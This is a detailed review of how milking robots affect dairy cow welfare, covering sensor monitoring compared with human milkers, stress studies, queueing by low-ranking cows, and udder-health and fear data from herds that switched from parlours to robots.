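# Automatic milking and the monitoring of cow welfare without routine human contact

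## How robot milking works and what the milker used to notice

An automatic milking system, or milking robot, is a machine that identifies, cleans, milks and releases a dairy cow with no person present, usually when the cow chooses to enter. In parlour milking, the older method, people bring the herd to a milking area at fixed times, usually twice a day, and attach the machine to each cow by hand. *Unlocking insights* (Gislon, Bava and colleagues, 2024), a text-mining survey of 427 publications on robots and cow welfare, dates the first robot milking to 1986, at an experimental farm in Lelystad, the Netherlands, and the first robot on a commercial farm to 1992.

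Farmers buy milking robots mainly to get away from the milking schedule. *The evolving world of precision dairy technology* (Endres, 2018), a review from the University of Minnesota, lists lifestyle, labour management and the farmer's own health as the usual reasons. *Where Are Dairy Farms Investing—and Why?*, an article from the German Agricultural Society (DLG), adds that qualified milkers have become hard to find. When people did the milking, they saw and touched every cow in the herd, whether or not anyone suspected she was ill. Robots end that routine contact, though presumably few farmers install them for that reason. The welfare question is what, if anything, has replaced that contact.

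### How common the robots are

In the most recent count, 707 of the 1,762 herds in Denmark's national milk-recording scheme (40.1%) had robots on 15 July 2026, according to *Mælkekvalitet og antal AMS i Danmark* (2026), a table from the Danish farm-advisory organisation SEGES. Those herds held only 33.6% of the cows because they were smaller, averaging about 236 cows against 313 in the herds without robots. In the Netherlands, about one dairy farm in three milked with robots in 2023, according to Mons's Dutch trade-press article *Robot populairst bij nieuwbouw of renovatie*.

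Canada is further behind, with robots in 18% of its milk-recorded barns. Agriculture and Agri-Food Canada's *Dairy barns by type in Canada* (2024) lists 1,137 such barns with robots and 5,096 without. The figures are labelled 2023, though one heading is dated 2017. About 94% of the robot barns are free-stall barns, where cows walk about loose, while 73% of the barns without robots are tie-stall barns, where each cow is tethered in her place. Comparing Canadian farms that use robots with those that don't therefore largely means comparing loose cows with tethered ones.

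Worldwide figures are less certain. *Challenges and Tendencies of Automatic Milking Systems (AMS)* (Cogato, Brščić and colleagues, 2021) cites a manufacturers' estimate of 50,000 robots by 2020, 90% of them in Europe. Gislon and colleagues still give 50,000 in 2024, so the true number is probably higher by now. Cogato and colleagues also cite a forecast that robots would milk half the cows in north-western Europe by 2025. In Denmark, one of the countries where robots are most widely used, the share was a third in 2026.

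### One cow's visit

Most robots are single boxes with one arm, and each serves around 60 cows. In a barn with free traffic, a cow can reach the stalls, the feed and the box whenever she likes. In guided traffic, one-way gates lead her to a selection gate, which sends her towards the robot if she is due for milking. Either way, she has to walk into the box herself, and she does so mainly for the pelleted feed she gets there.

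Once she is inside, a reader scans her electronic tag and the software looks up her record. It typically compares the time since her last milking and her predicted yield with limits the farmer has set. If she has come back too soon, the gate lets her out unmilked and the software logs a refused visit. If she is due, the machine drops her ration into the trough and the arm moves under her.

The robot first cleans the teats with brushes or a washing cup. Endres cites a literature review in which 8% of teat cleanings failed because of the machine and another 4% because of the cow, who might, for instance, kick the device off. In one study in the review, the robot brushed all four teats in only 67% of cleanings, though the best farm managed more than 95%. Newer machines may well do better. De Koning judged in *Automatic milking*, a 2004 account of a European Union research project on the robots,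 that cleaning by a device was better than no cleaning but not as good as cleaning by hand.

Lasers or cameras then find the teats, and the arm attaches four cups. A cow's udder has four separate glands, called quarters, each with its own teat, and one quarter can be infected while the others are healthy. The robot milks each quarter separately and takes each cup off when that quarter runs dry, so it overmilks less than a machine that removes all four cups together. If the arm cannot attach the cups, or the cow does not complete the milking, the software logs a failed visit.

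Sensors measure the milk as it flows. The measurements vary by brand and by what the farmer has paid for, but they commonly include yield, flow, colour, temperature and electrical conductivity, which is how well the milk carries current. Some robots also weigh the cow, and some count the cells in her milk. The machine keeps milk out of the tank if it looks abnormal or comes from a cow on antibiotics. Then it disinfects the teats and opens the exit gate. With 60 cows each milked 2.5 to 3 times a day, one robot finishes a cow every eight to ten minutes, day and night.

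That tight timetable matters most to low-ranking cows. Endres describes a simulation based on 15,000 milkings in an Israeli robot herd. On a simulated normal day, a high-ranking cow waited 3.5 minutes for her turn, a middle-ranking cow 10 minutes and a low-ranking cow 69 minutes. On a simulated crowded day, after the robot had been out of service for a while, the low-ranking cow waited 412 minutes, nearly seven hours. A robot that reads tags only at its own entrance doesn't record the cows waiting outside. In a barn with free traffic, a cow who queues, gives up and lies down again therefore leaves the same data as one who never came.

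### The farmer's day around the robot

The farmer first sees the herd as a list on a screen. The software issues an alert when a cow's data cross a threshold and someone should check her. Each manufacturer uses its own undisclosed formula to combine the measurements into a daily list of cows that need attention. According to de Koning, the farmer goes through the list two or three times a day, looks at the cows on it, cleans the robot, and brings in the cows that are overdue for milking.

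These overdue animals are called fetch cows because a person has to go and bring them to the robot. *Encouraging Voluntary Visits in Automatic Milking Systems*, a University of Wisconsin extension guide by Goldsmith, gives the typical number as about three cows per robot per day, or 4% of the herd, though some surveys put it as high as 25%. Farmers estimated that fetching took about 50 minutes a day for each robot, with a range from 5 minutes to two hours.

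Fetching limits how long a cow can go unmilked, but the longest gap can be well above the farmer's cut-off for fetching her. Suppose the farmer fetches three times a day and takes every cow last milked more than 12 hours ago. A cow just short of 12 hours can go unmilked until the next round, eight hours later, so the longest gap is 20 hours, as de Koning points out. In a Dutch study of 124 robot farms that de Koning cites, almost half fetched only twice a day, which by the same arithmetic makes their longest gap about 24 hours.

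The fetch list is the closest thing a robot farm has to a symptom list, because healthy cows mostly come to be milked on their own. King and colleagues, whose study Goldsmith cites, found that lame cows in robot herds were 2.2 times as likely as other cows to need fetching, and mastitis and other illnesses also raise the odds. Goldsmith therefore tells farmers to check each fetch cow for illness or injury before assuming that she is just lazy. However, the farmer sets the criteria for the list, and loosening them shortens it without making the cows any healthier. The list also includes cows that have recently calved, which are fetched for training, often several times a day, until they learn the routine.

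The rest of the work is maintenance. Because milking never stops, somebody has to be on call at all hours; in 2004 a typical farm had a failure alarm about once a fortnight. Barn jobs such as scraping manure and bedding the stalls are now done with the cows present, since the herd no longer leaves for the parlour. De Koning reports a usual labour saving of 10%, and 20% from another survey. The farmer is therefore still in the barn for much of the day, but no part of the job now requires them to pass every cow.

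### Mastitis, lameness and animals that show little

Much of what a milker looks for is signs of two conditions. Mastitis is inflammation of the udder, nearly always from bacteria that enter through the teat. A person can see clinical mastitis because the milk has clots or flakes or turns watery. In worse cases the quarter swells and feels hot and hard, and the cow may run a fever. Subclinical mastitis has no visible sign, so farmers and vets infer it from the somatic cell count, the number of body cells in a millilitre of milk. Most of these are immune cells, which move into an infected quarter in large numbers, and a common rule of thumb treats a cow above 200,000 as probably infected. The milk's conductivity also rises, because inflamed tissue lets salts leak into it from the blood. Conductivity is the most common mastitis measure in robots because it is cheap and instant, but Endres notes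 that it is an inadequate test on its own, so most robots combine it with other readings.

Lameness is abnormal gait, usually caused by painful foot disease. It tends to develop slowly. A cow may first take shorter steps, then arch her back as she walks, and only later obviously favour one leg. In a robot herd, lameness can also disrupt milking, because a cow who finds walking painful may not come to the robot for its pellets, whereas in a parlour herd somebody walks her in.

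Neither condition is obvious early on, and a cow cannot report pain. The usual explanation for why cattle show so little is that they are prey animals. Predators pick out animals that limp or lag, so evolution favoured those that carry on as normally as they can for as long as they can. This explanation is plausible but hard to test directly. Whatever the reason, a cow has often been ill for days by the time she looks ill to a passer-by. Research that Goldsmith cites found changes in how often cows came for milking up to a week before anyone diagnosed their mastitis.

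The robot can log small shifts in behaviour that a person tends to miss. But the behaviour it logs best is visits to the box, which it rewards with pellets, so an unwell cow's visits may still look normal. Endres warns that a recently calved cow who feels unwell may go on eating all her pellets in the box while eating less of the mixed feed in the rest of the barn.

### What the milker perceived, and what has replaced it

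In a parlour the cows file in and stand in a row, usually with the milker in a pit at udder height. A careful milker squirts the first few streams of milk from each teat by hand (stripping) and checks them for clots. While wiping the teats, the milker feels whether a quarter is hot or hard, and a flinch or a kick shows that something hurts. The milker also sees each cow walk in and out, with thin cows and cut hocks visible at eye level. Cows keep to a fairly steady order, so the milker can notice when one that usually comes in early is among the last.

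This describes a milker at their best. Someone who milks 60 cows an hour has a minute for each, mostly spent looking at an udder from behind, and a hired hand on a cold morning may skip the stripping altogether. Still, parlour milking guaranteed the opportunity to check every cow at every milking.

De Koning wrote that the robot has to take over the "eyes, ears and hands" of the milker. European law set a narrower target in the draft hygiene rule that de Koning quotes, which required that milk be "checked for abnormalities by the milker or by a method achieving similar results". The rule was meant to protect people who drink the milk, so it covers the milker's check of the milk but not of the cow's gait, wounds or condition. The table lists these other checks. Its third column assumes that the farmer has bought the relevant sensors, several of which are optional extras.

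| Signal | What the milker perceived | What a robot or wearable sensor records | What nothing records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal milk | Clots, flakes, blood or watery milk in the first streams | Conductivity, colour and temperature; cell count on some models | The look and texture of the first streams |
| Sore or swollen udder | Heat, hardness and swelling under the hand | A drop in yield or a change in the milk of one quarter | Tenderness, and swelling that has not yet changed the milk |
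| Dirty teats | Dirt, which the milker could wipe until it was gone | Whether the cleaning device made contact, on some models | Whether the teat is clean |
| Gait | Each cow's walk, in and out | Fewer visits and less activity; automatic lameness scoring as an option | Which foot hurts; on most farms, the gait itself |
| Late arrival | A cow out of her usual place in the order | Hours since last milking, and the overdue list | Why she stayed away; time spent queuing |
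| Thinness | Hips, spine and tail head, seen from behind | Body weight; a 3D camera for body condition as an option | Fat cover, where there is no camera |
| Wounds and discharges | Cuts, swollen hocks, a discharge after calving | Nothing direct | The wound, until it changes yield or behaviour |
| Flinching and kicking | The movement, and often what set it off | Failed attachments and cups that come off early | Whether pain, fear or a fly caused it |
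| Appetite | Little, except where the parlour fed the cows | Pellets eaten in the box; minutes spent chewing cud | Each cow's intake at the shared feed bunk |
| *Gained:* output of each quarter | At best the yield of the whole udder | Yield and conductivity per quarter at every milking | |
| *Gained:* visit times | Nothing between milkings | Every visit, including refused and failed ones | What happened on the way to the box |
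| *Gained:* the night | Nothing | Activity and cud-chewing round the clock | How the cow looked |

Sensors can store a week of conductivity readings for 240 quarters, which no milker could remember, and a collar can count the minutes a cow spends chewing cud at any hour. But a milker could see a limp or a gash directly, while a sensor usually registers a consequence, such as a missed visit, which may have other causes or appear late. Wounds and dirt have hardly any consequences that a sensor could measure. Endres, who is enthusiastic about the robots in general, says flatly that a robot cannot tell a dirty udder from a clean one and that the technology "will not replace a human caretaker".

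### Observation, handling and care

People who worry about robot milking often speak of lost "human contact". The phrase covers observing the cow, handling her, and carrying out the care tasks that a milker did during milking, and any one of these can change without the others.

Figures that Goldsmith reports from a farm in Tennessee suggest how unevenly cows can be observed after the switch to robots. Over seven months, only 5% of the herd was on the fetch list on any given day, and 20% never appeared on it. In a parlour that milks twice a day, each of those cows would have passed a milker more than 400 times. This comparison overstates the difference, because farmers with robots also see cows when they check alert lists and clean stalls, and because a cow who always comes to the robot is more likely to be well. But milkers used to see apparently healthy cows in the course of milking, whereas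 on a robot farm somebody has to decide to look at them.

Less handling, however, may be good for the cow. In parlour milking, people round up the whole herd and crowd it into a pen twice a day. Some do it quietly; others shout or use a stick. A robot ends that for most of the herd. Injections, foot trimming and being made to get up and walk remain, and these tend to be unpleasant. A cow who used to meet people at routine milkings may now meet them mainly when something unpleasant is about to happen. Cows could therefore become calmer or more fearful, and only measurements can show which. The usual measure is avoidance distance, which is how near a person can come before the cow moves away. Much will depend on the farm. Goldsmith recommends low-stress routines for training cows to the robot, and a young cow whose early meetings with people and the machine end with feed may come to like both.

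Milkers also did small care tasks, only some of which the robot has taken over. It now washes and disinfects teats, with the failures described above, and it is more reliable than a tired person at keeping a treated cow's milk out of the tank, provided somebody has entered her number correctly. It does not rub ointment into a cracked teat or hold a cow back for the vet. In a parlour these jobs took a moment because the cow was already standing still within arm's reach. In a robot barn, each one needs a separate trip to find her and a place to put her. This is why Endres passes on the advice to build a sorting pen for treatment and hoof care, and a bedded area beside the robot for lame, injured and recently calved cows. Without them, even a farmer who has noticed a problem has a reason to put off treating it.

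A farm can change one of these without the others. A farmer who walks slowly through the barn twice a day still observes the cows but doesn't herd them, and one who goes in only to fetch or treat cows does roughly the reverse. But switching from a parlour to a robot changes all three at once, so a study may find both calmer cows and slower detection of disease in the same herd without contradiction.

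## Experiments comparing cows milked by robots and in parlours

Researchers need only a few dozen cows and a few weeks to test whether robots make milking calmer, but far more of both to test whether anyone finds the sick cows. Several European groups ran the smaller kind of study in the early 2000s, when the robots were still fairly new, and a few have since. Their results on the milking itself conflict. They agree more closely that most cows get used to the milking box within a couple of weeks, and that young and low-ranking cows have the hardest time getting into it.

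### How to tell whether a cow is stressed

A cow's heart beats faster when she is stressed, but also when she has just walked across the barn. Researchers therefore also measure heart rate variability, the small differences in the time between beats. In a resting animal the vagus nerve keeps adjusting the heart, so the intervals vary, but under stress they become more even.

The other common measure is cortisol, a hormone that the adrenal glands release under stress. *Minimally Invasive Markers of Stress and Production Parameters in Dairy Cows* (Jerram, Van Winden and Fowkes, 2020) reports that cortisol in blood and saliva reflects the last minutes or hours, cortisol in dung roughly the last day, and cortisol in hair a much longer period.

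Stepping and kicking are easy to record but hard to interpret. In *Human contact and the effects of acute stress on cows at milking*, Rushen, Munksgaard and colleagues (2001) milked cows alone in an unfamiliar room. The cows were plainly stressed, since their heart rates and cortisol rose and they gave less milk, but they kicked and lifted their legs less than usual, so a cow who stands still may be calm or frightened. Having a person present lowered the cows' heart rates when they were first isolated, but did not lower their cortisol or raise their milk yield. In *Inferring associations among behavior, hormonal, neurotransmitter and IgA responses of dairy cows*, Breitmeier, Brügemann and colleagues (2026) also found no simple match between behaviour and stress markers in the blood of 315 cows on five German robot farms.

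### Stress during milking

*Studies on step–kick behavior and stress of cows during milking* (Wenzel, Schönreiter-Fischer and Unshelm, 2003) reports the worst result for robots. Cows milked by robots stepped more than cows milked in a parlour and had considerably more cortisol in their milk. Their heart rates also rose in the last few minutes before they entered the milking box. This might have been dread, but walking and the expectation of feed could also raise a cow's heart rate. The cortisol is harder to explain away, but Wenzel and colleagues could not identify its cause, and because the two groups came from different herds, the difference may have had nothing to do with the robot.

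Hagen, Lexer and colleagues (2004), in *Milking of Brown Swiss and Austrian Simmental cows in a herringbone parlour*, found by contrast that cows milked by robots kicked and stepped less than those milked in the parlour. But they compared only normal, successful milkings, which leaves out the failed attachments that might upset a cow most.

In the broadest comparison, *Milk cortisol concentration in automatic milking systems compared with auto-tandem milking parlors*, Gygax, Neuffer and colleagues (2006) sampled whole herds on twelve farms. Milk cortisol averaged 1.15 nanomoles per litre on robot farms with guided traffic, 1.02 on those with free traffic and 1.01 in the parlours. None of these differences was statistically significant, and all were smaller than the ordinary difference between morning and evening milkings (1.24 against 1.01).

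The clearest result in favour of robots comes from a Hungarian farm where the parlour milking was rough. Jurkovich, Kézér and colleagues (2017), in *Heart rate, heart rate variability, faecal glucocorticoid metabolites and avoidance response*, watched a single milker move and milk the herd, often shouting at the cows and sometimes hitting them. Two months after the farm installed a robot, cortisol in the cows' dung had fallen by almost two-thirds. Their heart rate variability also indicated less stress before and during milking, but the published table mistakenly repeats the resting figures in place of these, so readers cannot check the size of the difference. Eight of the 27 cows were missing from the second round because they had calved or could not adjust to the robot, and leaving out those that could not adjust biases the comparison in the robot's favour. The study is decent evidence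 that a robot is better than a milker who hits cows, but weaker evidence about how robots compare with competent milkers.

The type of parlour may explain part of the disagreement. In a herringbone parlour, the type used in Hagen's and Jurkovich's studies, cows stand side by side at an angle and the whole row leaves together, so a cow who finishes early waits for the slowest. On the Hungarian farm that wait averaged 4.8 minutes, compared with 0.3 minutes in the robot. In an auto-tandem parlour each cow has her own stall and leaves when she is done, much as she would with a robot. Gygax and colleagues used auto-tandem parlours and found no difference in cortisol. According to Jurkovich and colleagues, the same group reported in a second paper (2008) that cows had higher heart rates and lower heart rate variability in the robots. Robots may well be better than some parlours and not others,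 but with so few studies the pattern could be chance.

Jurkovich and colleagues also report the results of Hopster and colleagues (2002), who compared cows in their first lactation. The cows milked by robots had lower heart rates and less adrenaline than those milked in parlours, but cortisol in their blood and dung did not differ.

Some of the stress may arise outside milking. Hagen's group (2005) found no difference in heart measures during milking, but both they and Gygax's group (2008) found signs of more stress in robot cows while they were lying down. Jurkovich and colleagues found no such difference on the farm they studied. Lexer, Hagen and colleagues (2009), in *Time budgets and adrenocortical activity of cows milked in a robot*, filmed cows round the clock and measured cortisol in their dung. They found no evidence that the robot raised cortisol or disrupted the time cows spent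 lying and feeding. However, the robot served fewer than half as many cows as its maker recommended, so there was little competition for it.

| Study | Cows | How the groups arose | Period | Result with the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenzel and colleagues | 39 robot, 15 parlour | Random draw from each herd | Morning or afternoon milkings | More stepping, higher milk cortisol |
| Hagen and colleagues | 23 robot, 19 parlour | Each cow used to one system only | Two to six milkings per cow | Less stepping and kicking |
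| Gygax and colleagues | Herds of 20 to 54 on 8 robot and 4 parlour farms | Whole farms | At least a day per farm | No difference in milk cortisol |
| Lexer and colleagues | 30 in each system | Separate groups in identical housing | Six two-day blocks per experiment | No difference in dung cortisol; longer waits for some cows |
| Jurkovich and colleagues | 27 before, 19 after | Same cows, no control group | March and May of one year | Lower dung cortisol, less stress around milking |
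| Jerram and colleagues | 10 for saliva, 12 for hair | Same cows, no control group | Six weeks before to ten months after | No lasting rise in cortisol |

### The first days with a robot

Cows are usually alarmed the first time they enter a milking robot, but not for long. In *Physiological and behavioural effects of changeover from conventional to automatic milking*, Weiss, Moestl and Bruckmaier (2005) drove 17 cows who had never used a robot into the milking box twice a day for three days before milking them there. On the first visit, staff had to push the cows in, and the cows' heart rates rose 31 beats a minute above their resting level. The rise was only 12 beats a minute in nine cows who had used the robot in an earlier lactation. By the second visit, the newcomers' heart rates no longer differed clearly from those in the parlour.

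The newcomers took longer to start entering the robot unprompted. Only 4% of their visits were voluntary on the first day of robot milking, but the share reached 63% on the fifth day and 94% on the tenth. "Voluntary" overstates the cows' freedom, because the gates let a cow reach her feed only through the robot unless it had milked her recently. The experienced cows walked into the robot within five hours of joining the robot group, although they had not used it for about 80 days.

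At their first robot milking, cows that had moved from the parlour gave on average 67% of their parlour yield, and one gave 8%. Stress can stop a cow letting down her milk. Some of the shortfall persisted, and the cows averaged 87% of their parlour yield over the first 15 robot milkings. Cortisol in their dung did not rise, which suggests that the stress at each milking was brief.

Calving, the herd and milking are all new to heifers, meaning cows in their first lactation. *Comparing the milking behaviour of primiparous vs. multiparous Holstein and Jersey cows* (Munoz-Boettcher, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) analysed 28,165 milkings from 2,138 cows on a Texas farm where people bring the herd to a bank of 22 robots twice a day. In the first week after calving, Holstein heifers kicked the cups off in about 10% of milkings and Jersey heifers in 17%. The heifers' odds of doing so were 3.4 times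 those of older Holsteins and 8.3 times those of older Jerseys. By the fourth week the ratios had dropped to 1.3 for Holsteins, which was no longer a clear difference, and 1.7 for Jerseys. The study shows that heifers get used to robots, but they also settle down in parlours, and it doesn't show which happens faster. One of the researchers works for DeLaval, which makes the robots.

### Queueing and social rank

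In a parlour, people make sure that every cow gets her turn, but in a robot barn the cows compete for turns, and the bigger and older ones tend to win. The simulation that Endres describes predicted long waits for low-ranking cows, and observations of real herds support this. Lexer and colleagues found that low-ranking cows waited longer in front of the robot when the traffic was guided, even though the robot was lightly used.

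Solano, Halbach and colleagues (2022), in *Milking time behavior of dairy cows in a free-flow automated milking system*, filmed 40 cows for two days in a Wisconsin pen where 59 cows shared one robot. The cows waited an average of 88 minutes a day. Solano and colleagues compare this favourably with parlour herds, where an earlier study found that cows spent 2.7 hours a day away from the pen for milking. But individual cows' waits ranged from 5 minutes to more than 5 hours a day. On the Hungarian farm, no cow waited more than 53 minutes for a parlour milking, so every cow's daily wait was under two hours. A robot can therefore shorten the average wait while making it much longer for a few cows.

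The cows with long waits in Wisconsin were mainly heifers early in lactation, who waited about two hours a day on average. The farm had not trained them to use the robot. Dominant cows shoved past the end of a gate to get in ahead of them, and some cows coming out of the box pushed others out of the line. Cows who waited two hours or more lay down for 9.5 hours a day, compared with 11.1 hours for the other cows. This matters because long milking times and short rest are associated with more lameness in parlour herds.

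The cameras recorded 482 visits to the waiting area, of which 188 (39%) ended without the cow entering the robot. Some of those cows were probably standing about, but others will have given up.

Guided traffic can make the queue harder to leave. At Clemson University in South Carolina, cows due for milking pass through a gate into a small pen and cannot leave until the robot has milked them. *Impact of parity on cow stress, behavior, and production* (Davis, French and colleagues, 2023) compared 12 heifers with 12 older cows there, about three months after calving. The heifers spent an average of 69 minutes in the pen, and the older cows 24 minutes. One standard measure of heart rate variability was about half as high in the heifers, a sign of greater stress. The heifers also lay down for 9.3 hours a day, compared with 11.6 for the older cows. Young cows tend to lie down less anyway, but a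 study that Davis and colleagues cite put that difference at half an hour, compared with 2.3 hours here. Davis and colleagues had no parlour group, so it is unclear how much of these differences the robot caused.

In *Effects of milking frequency in automatic milking systems*, however, Helmreich, Wechsler and colleagues (2016) found no link between how often a cow was milked and the cortisol in her saliva. They studied 125 cows on eight Swiss farms, reasoning that cows who struggle to reach the robot would be milked less often, and looked for extra stress in those cows. But milking frequency is a poor measure of how long cows queue. The Clemson heifers waited almost three times as long as the older cows, but the robot milked them nearly as often (2.5 times a day against 2.8), so a farmer who checked only the number of milkings would have seen little wrong.

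### What a finding of no difference means

A small study that finds no difference between robots and parlours does not show that the two are equal. If the margins Gygax and colleagues give for their averages are standard errors, their data are consistent with milk cortisol being anywhere from about 20% lower to nearly 50% higher with guided-traffic robots than in parlours. Their study, which covered twelve farms, is one of the larger comparisons.

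Averages can also hide differences between cows. On the English farm that Jerram and colleagues followed, saliva cortisol did not change significantly across all the cows after the switch, but it fell in sound cows and not in lame ones. Ten cows are too few to settle the point, though a system that depends on walking would plausibly suit sound cows better. Nearly half the herd was moderately or severely lame both before the switch (46%) and after it (49%). Hair cortisol rose at six months and was back down at ten, but the six-month sample followed hot weather, so the season may explain the rise.

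Farms often change the barn when they change the milking system. *Lactating dairy cows adapt quickly to being milked* (Jacobs and Siegford, 2012) bases the conclusion in its title on a Michigan herd that moved into a new barn and switched to robots at the same time, according to Ag Proud's *Do cows adapt quickly to being milked by robots*. In such a herd, nobody can separate the effect of the robots from the effects of new stalls, floors and feeding places. Most of the direct comparisons also used robots from before 2010. Jerram's farm had a more recent model but no control group.

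Together, the experiments make it fairly likely that a healthy cow who is used to the robot finds milking there no more stressful than in a parlour. They do not test how sick cows fare, because the researchers mostly excluded them. Jurkovich and Helmreich enrolled only clinically healthy cows, and Helmreich dropped one that developed mastitis during the study. Solano excluded cows with mastitis or lameness, and Breitmeier excluded any with obvious abnormalities. These exclusions make sense when measuring stress, since illness itself can raise cortisol, but they removed the cows that most needed a milker to look at them each day.

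The experiments also reintroduced human contact, because to measure stress somebody had to strap a heart monitor round each cow's chest, take dung from her rectum twice a day or hold her still for a saliva sample. For those few days the cows in the robot groups probably got a closer inspection than most parlour cows ever do.

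## Herds followed from parlour to robot

The experiments mostly left out sick cows. Studies that follow working farms through the switch to robots usually include them and run for months or years. But few of these studies have comparison herds to separate the robot's effects from those of a new barn, new feed or a bigger herd. On the whole, the studies suggest that udder health often gets worse for a while and then largely recovers, and that cows become less afraid of people.

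### Reading a herd's health from its milk tank

Much of the evidence on udder health comes from bulk milk, the whole herd's milk mixed in the farm's cooling tank. Laboratories test it several times a month because dairies pay less for milk with too many cells or bacteria in it. Most farms therefore have records from long before they switched to robots.

The tank's somatic cell count is a fair guide to how much udder inflammation a herd has, but it depends on which cows' milk goes in. If 49 of 50 cows with equal yields have counts of 200,000 cells per millilitre and one has 3 million, the tank count is 256,000 when all their milk goes in. If the farmer spots the sick cow and keeps her milk out, the count is 200,000, though she is just as ill. A rise in the tank count can therefore mean that more cows have inflamed udders or that people are missing more of the cows that do.

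### Cell counts before and after the switch

In 2009, Hovinen, Rasmussen and Pyörälä published the study with the best design. Of their 182 Finnish farms, 88 moved to robots, while the other 94 changed their housing but kept milking conventionally. Moving cows from tie stalls to loose housing affects their udders and legs however they are milked, so without the comparison group the researchers could have mistaken effects of the new housing for effects of the robots. The farmers chose whether to buy a robot, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

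Castro, Pereira and colleagues (2017), in *Long-term variability of bulk milk somatic cell and bacterial counts*, summarise the Finnish result and an earlier Danish one. Cell counts fell after the first year with robots but stayed higher than before the switch. This is good evidence that udder health got worse on the farms that installed robots, but the summary covers only those farms. Judging how much of the decline the robots caused also requires knowing how the other 94 herds fared.

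Castro and colleagues had no comparison herds themselves, but they followed their farms for longer. They collected the official test results of 13 farms in Galicia, in north-western Spain, from two years before each farm installed robots to four years after. The averages came from 5,944 samples:

| Period | Somatic cells per ml | Bacteria per ml |
|---|---|---|
| Two years before | 263,000 | 29,000 |
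| First year with robots | 279,000 | 54,000 |
| Second year | 263,000 | 41,000 |
| Third year | 242,000 | 34,000 |
| Fourth year | 259,000 | 34,000 |

The cell count was about 6% higher in the first year, returned to its old level in the second and dipped below it in the third. It did not change significantly over the four years. The first-year rise of about 15,000 cells was small compared with the difference of about 40,000 between summer and winter. The bacterial count nearly doubled in the first year and was highest in the first three months. Bacteria can come from dirty teats, badly washed equipment or poor cooling as well as from infected udders, so their rise is a less reliable sign of the cows' health.

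These small differences are less certain than the statistical tests suggest, because the tests treat thousands of samples from only 13 farms as independent. The dip in the third year could reflect a good year on a few farms, or a trend in Spanish milk unrelated to robots. Still, a large and lasting deterioration would have been hard to miss in this series.

Results elsewhere are mixed. De Koning, Slaghuis and van der Vorst, in *Robotic milking and milk quality*, found a small but significant rise in cell counts after farms in the Netherlands, Germany and Denmark introduced robots. On the English farm that Jerram and colleagues followed, the count fell by 28%, to 157,000. Dilution probably explains part of the fall, because the cows gave about 11% more milk after the switch, and the same number of cells in that much more milk would lower the count by about 10%. Jerram and colleagues credit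 better teat preparation and a more consistent milking routine, which is possible, but they studied only one farm and had no control group.

### A German herd tested for infection

A high cell count does not identify the infection behind it. Katthöfer, Woudstra and colleagues (2025), in *Milking System Changeover and Effects Thereof on the Occurrence of Intramammary Infections*, tested milk for the bacteria themselves. They sampled each quarter of 138 cows on one German farm, three times in the two weeks before the farm started its four robots in May 2023 and three times in the three weeks after. They counted a new infection whenever a quarter's milk grew a bacterium that its previous sample had not.

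The average cell count of a quarter rose from about 12,000 two days before the switch to 60,000 eight days after it, but the rate of new infections did not change significantly (p = 0.988). Katthöfer and colleagues think the timing of the samples caused the rise. Before the switch, vets sampled the cows just before milking, when their udders were full. Afterwards, they drove the cows into the old parlour for sampling whether or not the robot had just milked them, and milk taken soon after a milking tends to contain more cells. This explanation is reasonable, and 60,000 is still a low count. Their claim that the tank count did not rise is weaker evidence, because all seven tank readings they list date from after the switch, so there is no earlier reading to compare them with.

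The p-value is also weak evidence that nothing changed, because the standard error of the estimated effect was 24 times as large as the estimate. The model was so imprecise that it could have missed a very large change in either direction. The raw figures look better with the robots. The vets found new infections in 26% of quarters at the two samplings before the switch for which they could count them, and in 17% at the three samplings after.

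Even that improvement may not be real. Contamination spoiled 22% of the samples at the first visit and about 10% at the next two, but only 2% to 3% after the switch. Most of the bacteria were species that also live on teat skin or in the barn, so some of the infections recorded early on may have come from contaminated samples. The study also excluded cows that had received antibiotics in the previous month or needed them during the study, which would exclude many of the worst mastitis cases. Its results are mildly reassuring, but only about the first three weeks on one farm.

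Katthöfer and colleagues also describe a small trial by Hamann and Reinecke with a more useful design. All 80 cows were milked conventionally for two months, then half of them moved to a robot. Because the two groups ran side by side, weather and season could not explain a difference between them. Udder health improved slightly in the robot group compared with the other group, though not significantly.

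The damage may also have shrunk as the machines and the advice to farmers improved. Van den Borne and colleagues, cited by Katthöfer and colleagues, found that udder health in Dutch herds worsened around the switch to robots, but less in 2019 than in 2007.

### The rise in Dutch cell counts

Dutch figures suggest that the problem may extend beyond early robots and the first year of use. The average bulk milk somatic cell count in the Netherlands fell steadily from 2002 to 2018 but has since risen, with a jump in 2022. In *Explaining trends in bulk milk somatic cell count from dairy herds*, Fabri, Scherpenzeel and colleagues (2026) used a regression model to study the period from 2018 to 2023. They linked the gradual rise to an increase in the number of herds with robots, the average age of cows and the size of herds.

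Two other changes partly explain the jump in 2022. The average milk price doubled from €30 to €60 per 100 kilograms, which may have led farmers to keep cows with high cell counts that they would otherwise have culled. The Dutch milk laboratory also recalibrated its cell-count test to a European standard on 1 January 2022, which changed the readings for the same milk.

The link with robots is a correlation, and farms that buy robots may also be expanding. It also doesn't show how long the effect lasts on each farm. If counts rise only in the first year or so, the national average will be higher while many farms are switching and will fall once they stop. If counts in robot herds stay higher permanently, the average will keep rising as robots spread. The Spanish series suggests a temporary rise, while the Finnish and Danish results suggest that some of it may last.

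### Less time with people, and less fear of them

Farmers with robots often say that their cows have become quieter. Wildridge, Thomson and colleagues (2017), in *2017 Proceedings Port Macquarie*, tested this on five Australian farms with 280 to 540 cows each. Four farms kept their cows at pasture and one kept them indoors. The researchers visited each farm in the six months before it switched to robots and again a year later. On each visit they followed the farmers for three days, recorded what the farmers did with the cows, and then tested about 70 cows.

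Farmers' time with the cows fell from an average of 5.6 hours a day to 2.6:

| Minutes a day | Parlour | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Milking | 246 | 1 |
| Fetching and moving cows | 83 | 74 |
| Feeding | 6 | 3 |
| Handling, such as insemination and hoof trimming | 3 | 18 |
| Other work close to the cows | 0 | 60 |

Nearly all of the saving came from milking. Farmers still spent over an hour a day moving cows, and spent more time than before on hands-on jobs such as hoof trimming. The hour of other work included cleaning and shifting fences, usually near a small group of cows. Building work on some farms made that hour longer than normal. On the indoor farm, total time with the cows went up because the farmer often fetched and checked them to get more milk.

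To measure avoidance distance, a researcher the cows did not know walked towards each cow's shoulder with a laser distance meter. The cows moved off at an average of 3.27 metres before the switch and 2.39 metres after it. The farmer then moved the cows one at a time through a gate. The share that ran fell from half before the switch to 29% a year later, and the share that slipped fell from 9% to 1%. Farmers had to talk or whistle to 15% of the cows to get them moving, up from 8%, apparently because the cows were less anxious to get away.

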